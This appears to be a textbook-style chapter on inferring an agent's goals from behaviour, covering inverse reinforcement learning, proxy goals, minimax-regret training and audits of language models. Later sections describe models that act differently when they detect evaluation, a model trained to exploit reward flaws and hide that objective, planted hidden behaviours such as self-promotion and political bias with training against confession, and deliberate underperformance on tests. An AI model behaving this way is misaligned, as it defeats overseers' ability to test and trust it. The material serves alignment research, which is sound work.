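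Even more rewards than this are possible if an observer sees only choices between certain outcomes. Network A scores a yellow line at 1, a yellow gem at 0.8 and a red line at 0.2. Cubing the scores gives 1, 0.512 and 0.008, and the agent still takes the same object from every pair. A gamble would distinguish the two rewards. If offered a red line for certain or a 10% chance of a yellow line, an agent with the original scores takes the red line (0.2 against 0.1), and one with the cubed scores takes the gamble (0.1 against 0.008). *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that if an agent's preferences among all gambles meet four consistency conditions, they determine its utilities up to positive scaling and an added constant.

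### Reading a reward from noisy choices

A perfectly optimal agent reveals little about its reward. If the reward is the same everywhere, for example, every action is optimal, so a constant reward is compatible with any behaviour. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, provided it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. A common model assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its choices, which measures how random they are. It then takes action a in state s with probability

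π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Here V(s) is the best total the agent can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes a first. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E averages over the next state. An observer who knows the dynamics, the discount and the noise level λ can fill in everything except V.

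Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number free per state, which is the value of V there.

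Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) explains that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved the corresponding result in 2002. In their model, each option gives the agent a changing payoff that the observer cannot see, so the agent's choices look random to the observer but are not. If these payoffs are suitably distributed, the choice probabilities are the same as above, and two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] for some potential Φ.

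Knowing λ also fixes the scale of the reward. Multiplying r, V and λ by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who does not know λ cannot tell a strong preference with much noise from a weak one with little.

### Two rooms and two buttons

An agent lives in two rooms, one empty and one with cheese. It can press a left or a right button. The right button takes it to the other room and the left button does nothing. The discount factor is 0.5. Consider two rewards:

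| Room and button | Reward R1 | Reward R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room, left | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room, right | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese room, left | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese room, right | 1 | −1 |

R1 rewards being in the cheese room. R2 rewards pressing the right button in the empty room and penalizes pressing it in the cheese room. R2 equals R1 plus a shaping term whose potential is 2 for the cheese room and 0 for the empty room. Under R2, pressing right in the empty room gives a reward of 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1.

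Under R1, staying in the cheese room is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. In the empty room, pressing right is therefore worth 1, and wasting a step by pressing left is worth 0.5. The same values hold under R2. In the cheese room, left is worth 2 and right 1.5 under R1, while left is worth 0 and right −0.5 under R2. Under both rewards, the agent does best by going to the cheese and staying there, and the better button leads by 0.5 in each room. Even an agent whose error rate depends on the size of the lead would therefore err equally often under R1 and R2.

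Now someone swaps the wires, so that the left button changes rooms and the right button does nothing. Under R1, the best policy is to press left in the empty room and right in the cheese room, which again leads to the cheese. Under R2, the agent can stay in the empty room and press right forever, earning 1 each time for a discounted total of 2. If it starts in the cheese room, it leaves, so the best policies under the two rewards now lead to different rooms.

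The telescoping proof does not rule this out, because it needs the potential of the room that the agent actually reaches, and R2 attaches the bonus to the button. A third reward, R3, attaches it to the movement, giving 1 for arriving in the cheese room, −1 for leaving it and 0 for staying in either room. Under the original wiring, R2 and R3 give the same reward at every step. After the swap, R3 leads to the cheese, as R1 does. Behaviour under the original wiring therefore cannot be used to distinguish R2 from R3, although only R3 is a harmless rewriting of R1.

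If a trained network's weights are fixed and its inputs don't show how the buttons are wired, it will press the same buttons after the swap, whatever reward anyone ascribes to it. The ambiguity matters when there is further optimisation, for example when engineers train the agent further under the new wiring or train a new agent on the reward they inferred from the old one. If the inputs do show the wiring, the network's behaviour on every input already covers both wirings, which narrows the candidate rewards.

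Cao and colleagues show that if an agent has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, its noisy choices in both determine the reward up to an added constant. The two wirings are different enough for this result to apply. If two tables of rewards for rooms and buttons give the same choices under both wirings, the difference between the tables must come from a potential under each wiring. Let d1 be the cheese room's potential minus the empty room's under the first wiring, and d2 the same quantity under the second.

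1. Within one room, compare the left button with the right. The swap reverses which button changes rooms, so d1 = −d2.
2. Add up the two buttons in each room and compare the rooms. These sums do not depend on which button does what, so d1 = d2.

Both differences must therefore be 0, so the potentials are constant and the two tables differ only by a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the general condition is that no non-trivial pair of potentials fits both environments.

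Economists often remove the freedom by assumption instead. In the method that Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar, the analyst assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. Kang calls this a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right while the environment stays the same. But if the observer of the two rooms sets the left button's reward to 0 in both, the result is R2. If the true reward is R1, predictions for the swapped wiring would be the reverse of the truth. The method is safe for such predictions only if the observer actually knows the reward they fix, as they might know the price of an engine.

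Many methods for inferring rewards make a similar choice implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that some popular ones treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming the agent is short-sighted. The inferred reward is then λ log π(a|s), which rewards the agent for taking the actions it already tends to take.

### Which freedom is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of evidence leave open about the reward. It groups together rewards that would produce the same data, and separately groups rewards that would give the same result in a given use, such as computing an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if rewards that produce the same data always give the same result.

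Some of the groups involve *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for different next states while keeping their average for each action the same. It also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition, which is how R2 and R3 differ.

| What the observer knows, in one environment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The expected return of every action in every state | Redistribution |
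| The policy of an agent with known noise | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Every optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Preferences among gambles over whole paths | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of path | Rewards for impossible transitions |

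In the last row, noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two paths are in value, while a noiseless comparison shows only which is better. This result assumes unlimited data and a known form of noise, and errors in human judgements are unlikely to follow that form exactly.

In an unchanged environment, most of this freedom is harmless if the aim is only to find an optimal policy, but it can become serious if the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution alone can give a reward any expected value for every state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed. Suppose that an action leads to states X and Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 in both cases. A learned reward of 5 for X and −5 for Y also averages 0, so behaviour in the original environment cannot reveal the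 error. If the probabilities become 80% and 20%, the learned reward averages 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, while the true average is still 0. Other learned rewards that average 0 in the original environment could make the new average any number.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action rules out redistribution but doesn't solve the problem, since R1 and R2 both have this form. Ambiguity between two rewards is harmless only if they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Positive scaling meets this condition, and so does potential shaping attached to the states the agent actually reaches, as long as the discount stays the same. R1 and R2 lead to the same behaviour only because of the present dynamics, so they are different goals, just as "fetch yellow things" and "fetch lines" were different goals that led to the same behaviour in training.

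### Maximizing R or minimizing −R

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and the *planner* p is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases.

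Without limits on the planner p, any reward fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. A more troubling alternative, because it looks almost sensible, pairs the negated reward −R with a planner −p that minimises rewards where p maximises them. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R). An agent in the two rooms might love cheese and pursue it well, or hate cheese and always choose the worst actions for avoiding it. Swapping the wires does not distinguish these two agents, because they press the same buttons as each other under either wiring.

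One might hope to choose the simplest pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails in two ways. The pair (−p, −R) takes only a few more symbols than (p, R), since the program needs just two extra minus signs. And some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also determines the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
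2. A short program turns the policy into a pair that fits. One such pair has the planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another has a planner that takes whatever pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes.
3. These pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum.

They argue that a believable account of a human would be longer because it must specify many biases in detail. For example, people pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect is stronger for some goods than for others. They present this last step as a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved.

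One reply is that the true pair could have the shortest program in a contrived programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their argument requires only that the language can briefly express operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum. That is a mild requirement, so the reply does not show that simplicity identifies the true pair in general.

Armstrong and Mindermann also propose a solution. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones will be enough. They cite an attempt to model an unknown planner that starts with one that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Starting there makes the search unlikely to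 end with a model of an agent that hates cheese but always finds it.

The argument may be weaker for trained networks than for people. A simplicity measure leaves (p, R) and (−p, −R) nearly tied, so modest evidence of another kind can separate them. Developers usually have such evidence, because they know that training kept weight changes that raised the reward. It is therefore reasonable to describe the trained network as competently pursuing something that correlated with reward in training. This evidence does not determine which of several such things the network pursues, and the description may be wrong if training stopped before the network became competent.

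The choice between the two pairs also makes no difference to predictions. On the predictive reading, the cheese-lover and the failed cheese-hater are equally goal-directed, because MEG does not distinguish seeking a reward from avoiding it. The choice matters when someone acts on the inferred reward. An assistant built to serve the agent would bring cheese to the cheese-lover and take it away from the failed cheese-hater.

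### Bounds on choices in new conditions

An agent's beliefs can also explain behaviour that might otherwise be attributed to its goal. Levine describes an experiment in which an observer who knows the agent's utility can infer its beliefs. The agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The observer varies how common the condition is and notes when the agent switches treatments.

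Suppose treatment B cures 60% of patients whether or not they have a certain condition, treatment A works only on those who have it, and the agent switches to A when 75% of patients have it. If the agent values all cures equally, it must believe that A cures 80% of patients with the condition, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. But an observer who does not know the agent's utility cannot rule out that it believes A always works on these patients and values a cure by A at only 0.8 of a cure by B. Levine notes that recovering both the goal and the model of the world from behaviour requires further assumptions.

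An agent's behaviour can still narrow the predictions of what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues calculate these limits for their medical AI and the second drug, which holds blood pressure at its improved value. As before, the observer knows what the AI maximises, and the AI's beliefs match the training data.

In training, 40% of patients already had the improved blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. They contribute 0.4 and 0.2 to the two average outcomes. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when the drug improves their blood pressure, so the agent may expect anything from no successes to all successes. It may therefore believe that treatment 1 will achieve between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1, in the agent's view, lies between

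0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits cannot be tightened without further assumptions. One of their two example models reaches the lower limit exactly. Since the range includes 0, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

This would change if the conditions were more familiar. If a share q of the training patients had the improved blood pressure, with the same success rates, the lower limit would be q − (0.5q + 1 − q) = 1.5q − 1. When q is above two thirds, this limit is positive, so the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose treatment 0. With q = 0.9, the agent must assign treatment 1 an advantage of at least 0.35.

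Bellot and colleagues then weaken their assumptions one at a time. In the table, −1 means that training behaviour gives no information, since outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

| What the observer assumes | Least advantage of treatment 1 | Least advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs match the training data exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
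| It pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases where the real outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The blood pressure mechanism has changed in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The range of possible rewards narrows if the agent has also learned the effects of its decisions in environments where someone had already fixed some of the relevant variables.

The third row is the most relevant to learned goals, because the agent pursues something other than the measured outcome. The limits are only a little wider than before, and the observer does not need to know how the proxy behaves under the new drug. But the 90% is an assumption about the agent's internals, and the observer cannot check it by watching which treatments the agent picks in training. If the observer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, both limits fall to −1.

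## Evidence that separates rival goals

Swapping the wires in the two rooms created a distinguishing situation, which separated the rewards R1 and R2. A developer who already suspects a particular proxy goal can build such a situation by hand, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow gem and the red line. Otherwise, the developer has to search for situations that would reveal a proxy goal.

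### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret* to guide the search. Regret is how far an agent's average reward on a level falls below the best any policy could earn there. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a program that picks levels to maximise the agent's regret, while the agent learns to minimise it.

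Suppose the reward is 1 for fetching a line. Network A has no regret when it chooses between a yellow line and an empty square, but it takes a yellow gem over a red line, which gives a regret of 1. The adversary will therefore keep offering it the gem and the red line, even if that choice made up only one in 100,000 of the original levels. The adversary doesn't need a list of possible proxies, because regret is high wherever the agent earns less true reward by pursuing a proxy.

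An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret could fail. If the cheese is walled off in some mazes, every policy earns 0 there, so the adversary could choose those mazes forever and the agent would learn nothing. Those mazes have a regret of 0, since no policy could do better.

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. In deployment, its average true reward is within ε of the maximum, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The proof is short:

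1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally on every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. Any policy within ε of that smallest value has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels.
3. The deployment mix is one of these.

In the earlier example, distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, and a policy within 0.02 of the best average reward could lose 0.45 in deployment. A policy within 0.02 of the smallest worst-case regret loses at most 0.02. This bound covers only levels the adversary can choose. It loosens in proportion to the adversary's errors, and also if the agent cannot see the whole level.

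### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Ordinary levels of this maze have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

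The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mix in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish maze.

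They compared this with two adversaries. The simpler one samples levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores those with the highest regret, and trains the agent only on stored levels. The more flexible one also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. Each adversary used one of two estimates of regret. The first subtracts the agent's current reward on a level from the highest reward the agent has earned there. The second replaces that highest reward with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates by solving the maze.

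With 1% distinguishing levels, every combination of adversary and estimate led the agent to the cheese in the corner maze, where ordinary training failed. The flexible adversary with the exact estimate did best, avoiding the proxy in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

The other combinations failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too small, because an adversary that samples levels can't store one it never draws. When the share was zero, the flexible adversary failed too, unless its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The worst result was in the key maze, where the flexible adversary with the estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earns a high reward there by luck. The highest reward seen so far is then well below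 the true maximum, so the level's estimated regret is low. Such errors can do more harm when the adversary has more freedom to choose levels.

Failure could also be partial. For each set-up in the corner maze, the researchers tested one trained agent with the cheese in 122 different positions and the walls unchanged. Agents trained with better methods, or on mixes with more distinguishing levels, reached the cheese in more of those positions. "Wants the cheese" therefore described some agents accurately in only part of the maze.

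Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the method assumes developers can train the agent in situations that distinguish its possible goals, for example in a simulator, and that the reward is correct in those situations. A maze simulator can move the cheese, but a simulator for a language model would have to include the unusual requests on which the model's possible goals differ.

A wrong reward can make the method counterproductive. When the engineer approves code with a subtle bug, the honest agent earns nothing and the evaluation simulator earns the full reward. The honest agent then has the higher regret, so the adversary would seek out these cases, and training on them would make the agent less honest.

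### What a finite test can establish

Developers of language models mostly rely on tests of behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that passing such tests cannot single out the objective a model has. The argument concerns *evaluation-aware* models, whose choices depend on some signal that carries information about whether they are in a test, such as the wording of their instructions. The model need not understand the signal. His theorem has three premises:

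- The evaluator sees behaviour on a finite set of interactions.
- The possible objectives include some whose choices depend on the signal.
- Two different objectives lead to the same choices throughout the test and to different choices elsewhere.

He concludes that the two objectives are indistinguishable under the test, a condition he calls *normative indistinguishability*. His proof is that if two models make the same choices on everything in the test, every possible record of the test is equally likely from both, so no rule that uses only the record can tell them apart.

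The result depends mainly on the third premise, which already supplies the pair that the test can't separate. Networks A and B satisfy this premise on the training objects, and neither depends on any signal about testing. The conclusion is open to doubt for a particular model if its training is unlikely to produce such a rival objective, a question the theorem does not address. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and allows that inductive bias could constrain behaviour outside the test.

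Evaluation awareness adds a different difficulty. Trying every possible input would reveal all of an ordinary network's choices. But if a model responds differently when an input contains a signal that it is being tested, and every test contains that signal, an evaluator could try every request and never see how the model responds without it. Removing or varying the signal would help.

Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let I be the *mutual information* between what the model observes and whether it is being tested, which measures how much the observations reveal about this. If testing and deployment are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), with I in natural-log units.

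Suppose a cue lets the model guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested or deployed. Then I is about 0.005, and the probability of an action can differ between testing and deployment by at most 10 percentage points. If the cue is right 90% of the time, I is about 0.37 and the limit rises to 86 points. A model that followed this second cue would differ by 80. Tests that closely resemble real use therefore constrain a model, but only on average across its choices. A model could stay well within the limit and still do rare harm, because an action that occurs in one deployment case in 200 and never in testing adds only half a point to the difference.

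His first illustration of the theorem is a simulated grid with a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes in the test layouts, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. One test without guardrails would have exposed the second agent. Both agents were written to behave this way, so the results don't show that training would produce an agent like the second.

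In the other illustration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to answer any request with the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when told that it was deployed. It chose the correct label for every new request. After he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it chose the correct label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases.

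He interprets the 84-point drop as the share of cases in which the model selected a different policy, but this is probably wrong. In his own counts, two thirds of the answers contained no label, and 959 of the other 960 said "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described. The model had learned to react to particular wording, and without it mostly stopped giving a label, so it is a poor example of a model that recognises tests. But because "comply" appeared only once in 2,880 attempts, the result does show that an evaluator who did not know the exact deployment wording would have had almost no chance of finding the second policy by rephrasing.

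### When internals on familiar inputs predict new behaviour

Evidence from inside the network might help separate rival goals if it can be collected on familiar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after its partner. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither, so strings like these can't show which rule a network uses. The string "())(" can, because it satisfies only the counting rule.

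All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they disagreed about strings like "())(". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The same approach worked with 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions from training sentences on which a simple word-order rule and a grammatical rule agreed.

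The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, some networks with these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule and others became better. The change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). If deleting a component changes nothing on familiar inputs, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component will not matter on other inputs.

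The prediction could work because tracking nesting was useful on familiar strings, so signs of it appeared in the networks' activations. Li and colleagues also had hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings they could check. A developer with one large model has no such collection to show which internal signs go with which rule, and the researchers caution that their method may not carry over.

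It also fails when the deciding feature stays silent on familiar inputs. Add a third hidden unit to network A, so that the score becomes

0.8 relu(x1) + 0.2 relu(x2) − 1.4 relu(x1 − x2 − 0.5).

On a yellow line and on an empty square, the new unit receives −0.5 and outputs 0. On a yellow gem it receives 0.5, and its readout of −1.4 lowers the gem's score from 0.8 to 0.1. The red line still scores 0.2, so the network now prefers the red line. A network with the same unit but a readout of 0 would prefer the gem. The two networks have the same activations on every training input, so no probe of those activations could tell them apart.

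The weights do reveal the difference, because anyone who knows what x1 and x2 stand for can see that the unit responds to things that are yellow but not line-shaped. In a large network, it is hard to know which of many inactive units to inspect. The unit's activation stays at 0 throughout training, so gradients can't remove it, but weight decay would slowly shrink its weights.

Li and colleagues found something similar in a few networks. Some one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the invalid training strings. The researchers suggest that this rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All the one-layer networks that did this were trained without weight decay, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

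### Audits for a planted objective

Researchers can check whether such evidence identifies a goal by planting one and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Four attempts on one model are too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed, and the same teams can't try again once they know the answer. In a separate auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

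Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which penalised confessions directly. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a target and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

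| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

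The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model that wrote many varied prompts, these tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Many different steering vectors can have similar effects, so a confession under one of them still needs to be checked. Other internal tools helped in some cases. For example, some models oppose AI regulation, but only when specific laws come up. For one group of these, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that splits activations into interpretable features. The features pointed to regulation as a topic to test, and the investigator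 confirmed the bias by asking about particular policies until it appeared in the model's answers.

Text that a model generates can also separate rival goals. Some models praised only Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so chat alone rarely exposed them. When the investigator had these models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed to the situation in which their behaviour changed. The investigator then compared how the models treated researchers from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

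The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. In the latter group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. In both groups given the stronger training, tools that use internals did worse on average than chat alone.

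It is unknown which group most resembles a model that acquires a bad goal by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training, so their models could be easier to audit. A more capable investigator might also do better with the same tools. Because every target has a planted behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none. Some planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, are more like habits than goals, and the investigator found several of these through ordinary conversation.

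### Arguments from simplicity and volume

The impossibility lemma of Friedl and colleagues assumes that training may return any capable agent. If training is known to favor some capable agents over others, that bias could still indicate the likely goal when the rival goals give the same result on every test.

The number of goals that fit the training data is, by itself, weak evidence about which goal a network will learn. Some argue that training will probably produce an unintended goal, because many goals fit the data and only one is intended. This follows only if all the fitting goals are about equally likely. If all functions that fit the data were about equally likely, networks would almost never generalise, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that some functions are far more common than others.

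A better approach is to measure how much of weight space leads to each solution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) does this for agents, using Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning. As ε gets smaller, the volume of weight settings around a solution whose regret is within ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the *local learning coefficient*, measures the solution's complexity, so in this theory simpler solutions tend to take up more of weight space. With ε = 0.01, a solution with λ = 2 has about 100 times as much volume as one with λ = 3, other things being equal.

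An idealised learner that has seen n episodes prefers the solution with the lower value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret in training. Early on, a simple policy with more regret can win. The learner switches to the better, more complex policy when n / log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in G.

For example, a mouse may learn "go to the corner" or "go to the cheese". Suppose the cheese policy has no regret and its λ is higher by 30, while the corner policy has a regret of 0.5 on each distinguishing level and none elsewhere. If distinguishing levels make up 10% of training, the difference in regret is 0.05, and the learner switches from the corner policy to the cheese policy after about 5,100 episodes. If they make up 1%, it switches after about 67,000. If there are none, it never switches. On this account, rare distinguishing levels can still change which policy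 is learned, but the learner needs much more training before they outweigh the advantage of a simpler proxy.

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction that agents learn simple policies first. They trained agents in an empty version of the corner maze. In their main example, the cheese was in the corner for a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the grid for the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimate of λ rose. The mouse therefore learned the proxy goal before the intended one, and a developer who stopped training at the second stage would have had an agent that pursued the proxy.

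An exact symmetry maps the weights around one setting onto the weights around its copy, with the same regret at every point, so the two settings have the same λ. But in every run, the estimate of λ fell gradually during the last stage, while the mouse's choices hardly changed. Weight settings with nearly the same function can therefore differ in λ, and renumbering or rotating hidden units could not produce that difference.

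These results are not yet enough to forecast which goal a network will learn. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to gradient descent is still open. They also estimated λ from networks whose behaviour they could already see, whereas a forecast would need λ for each candidate goal in advance. One could train a separate network for each goal, using data that identify that goal, estimate λ for each, and check whether a network trained on ambiguous data learns the goal with the lower λ.

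Which goal is simpler may depend on the network's design, so any claim that one goal is simpler than another has to specify the network. Among the bracket classifiers, weight decay, which is often thought to favour simple solutions, made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in networks with two. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either, depending on their settings and random seed.
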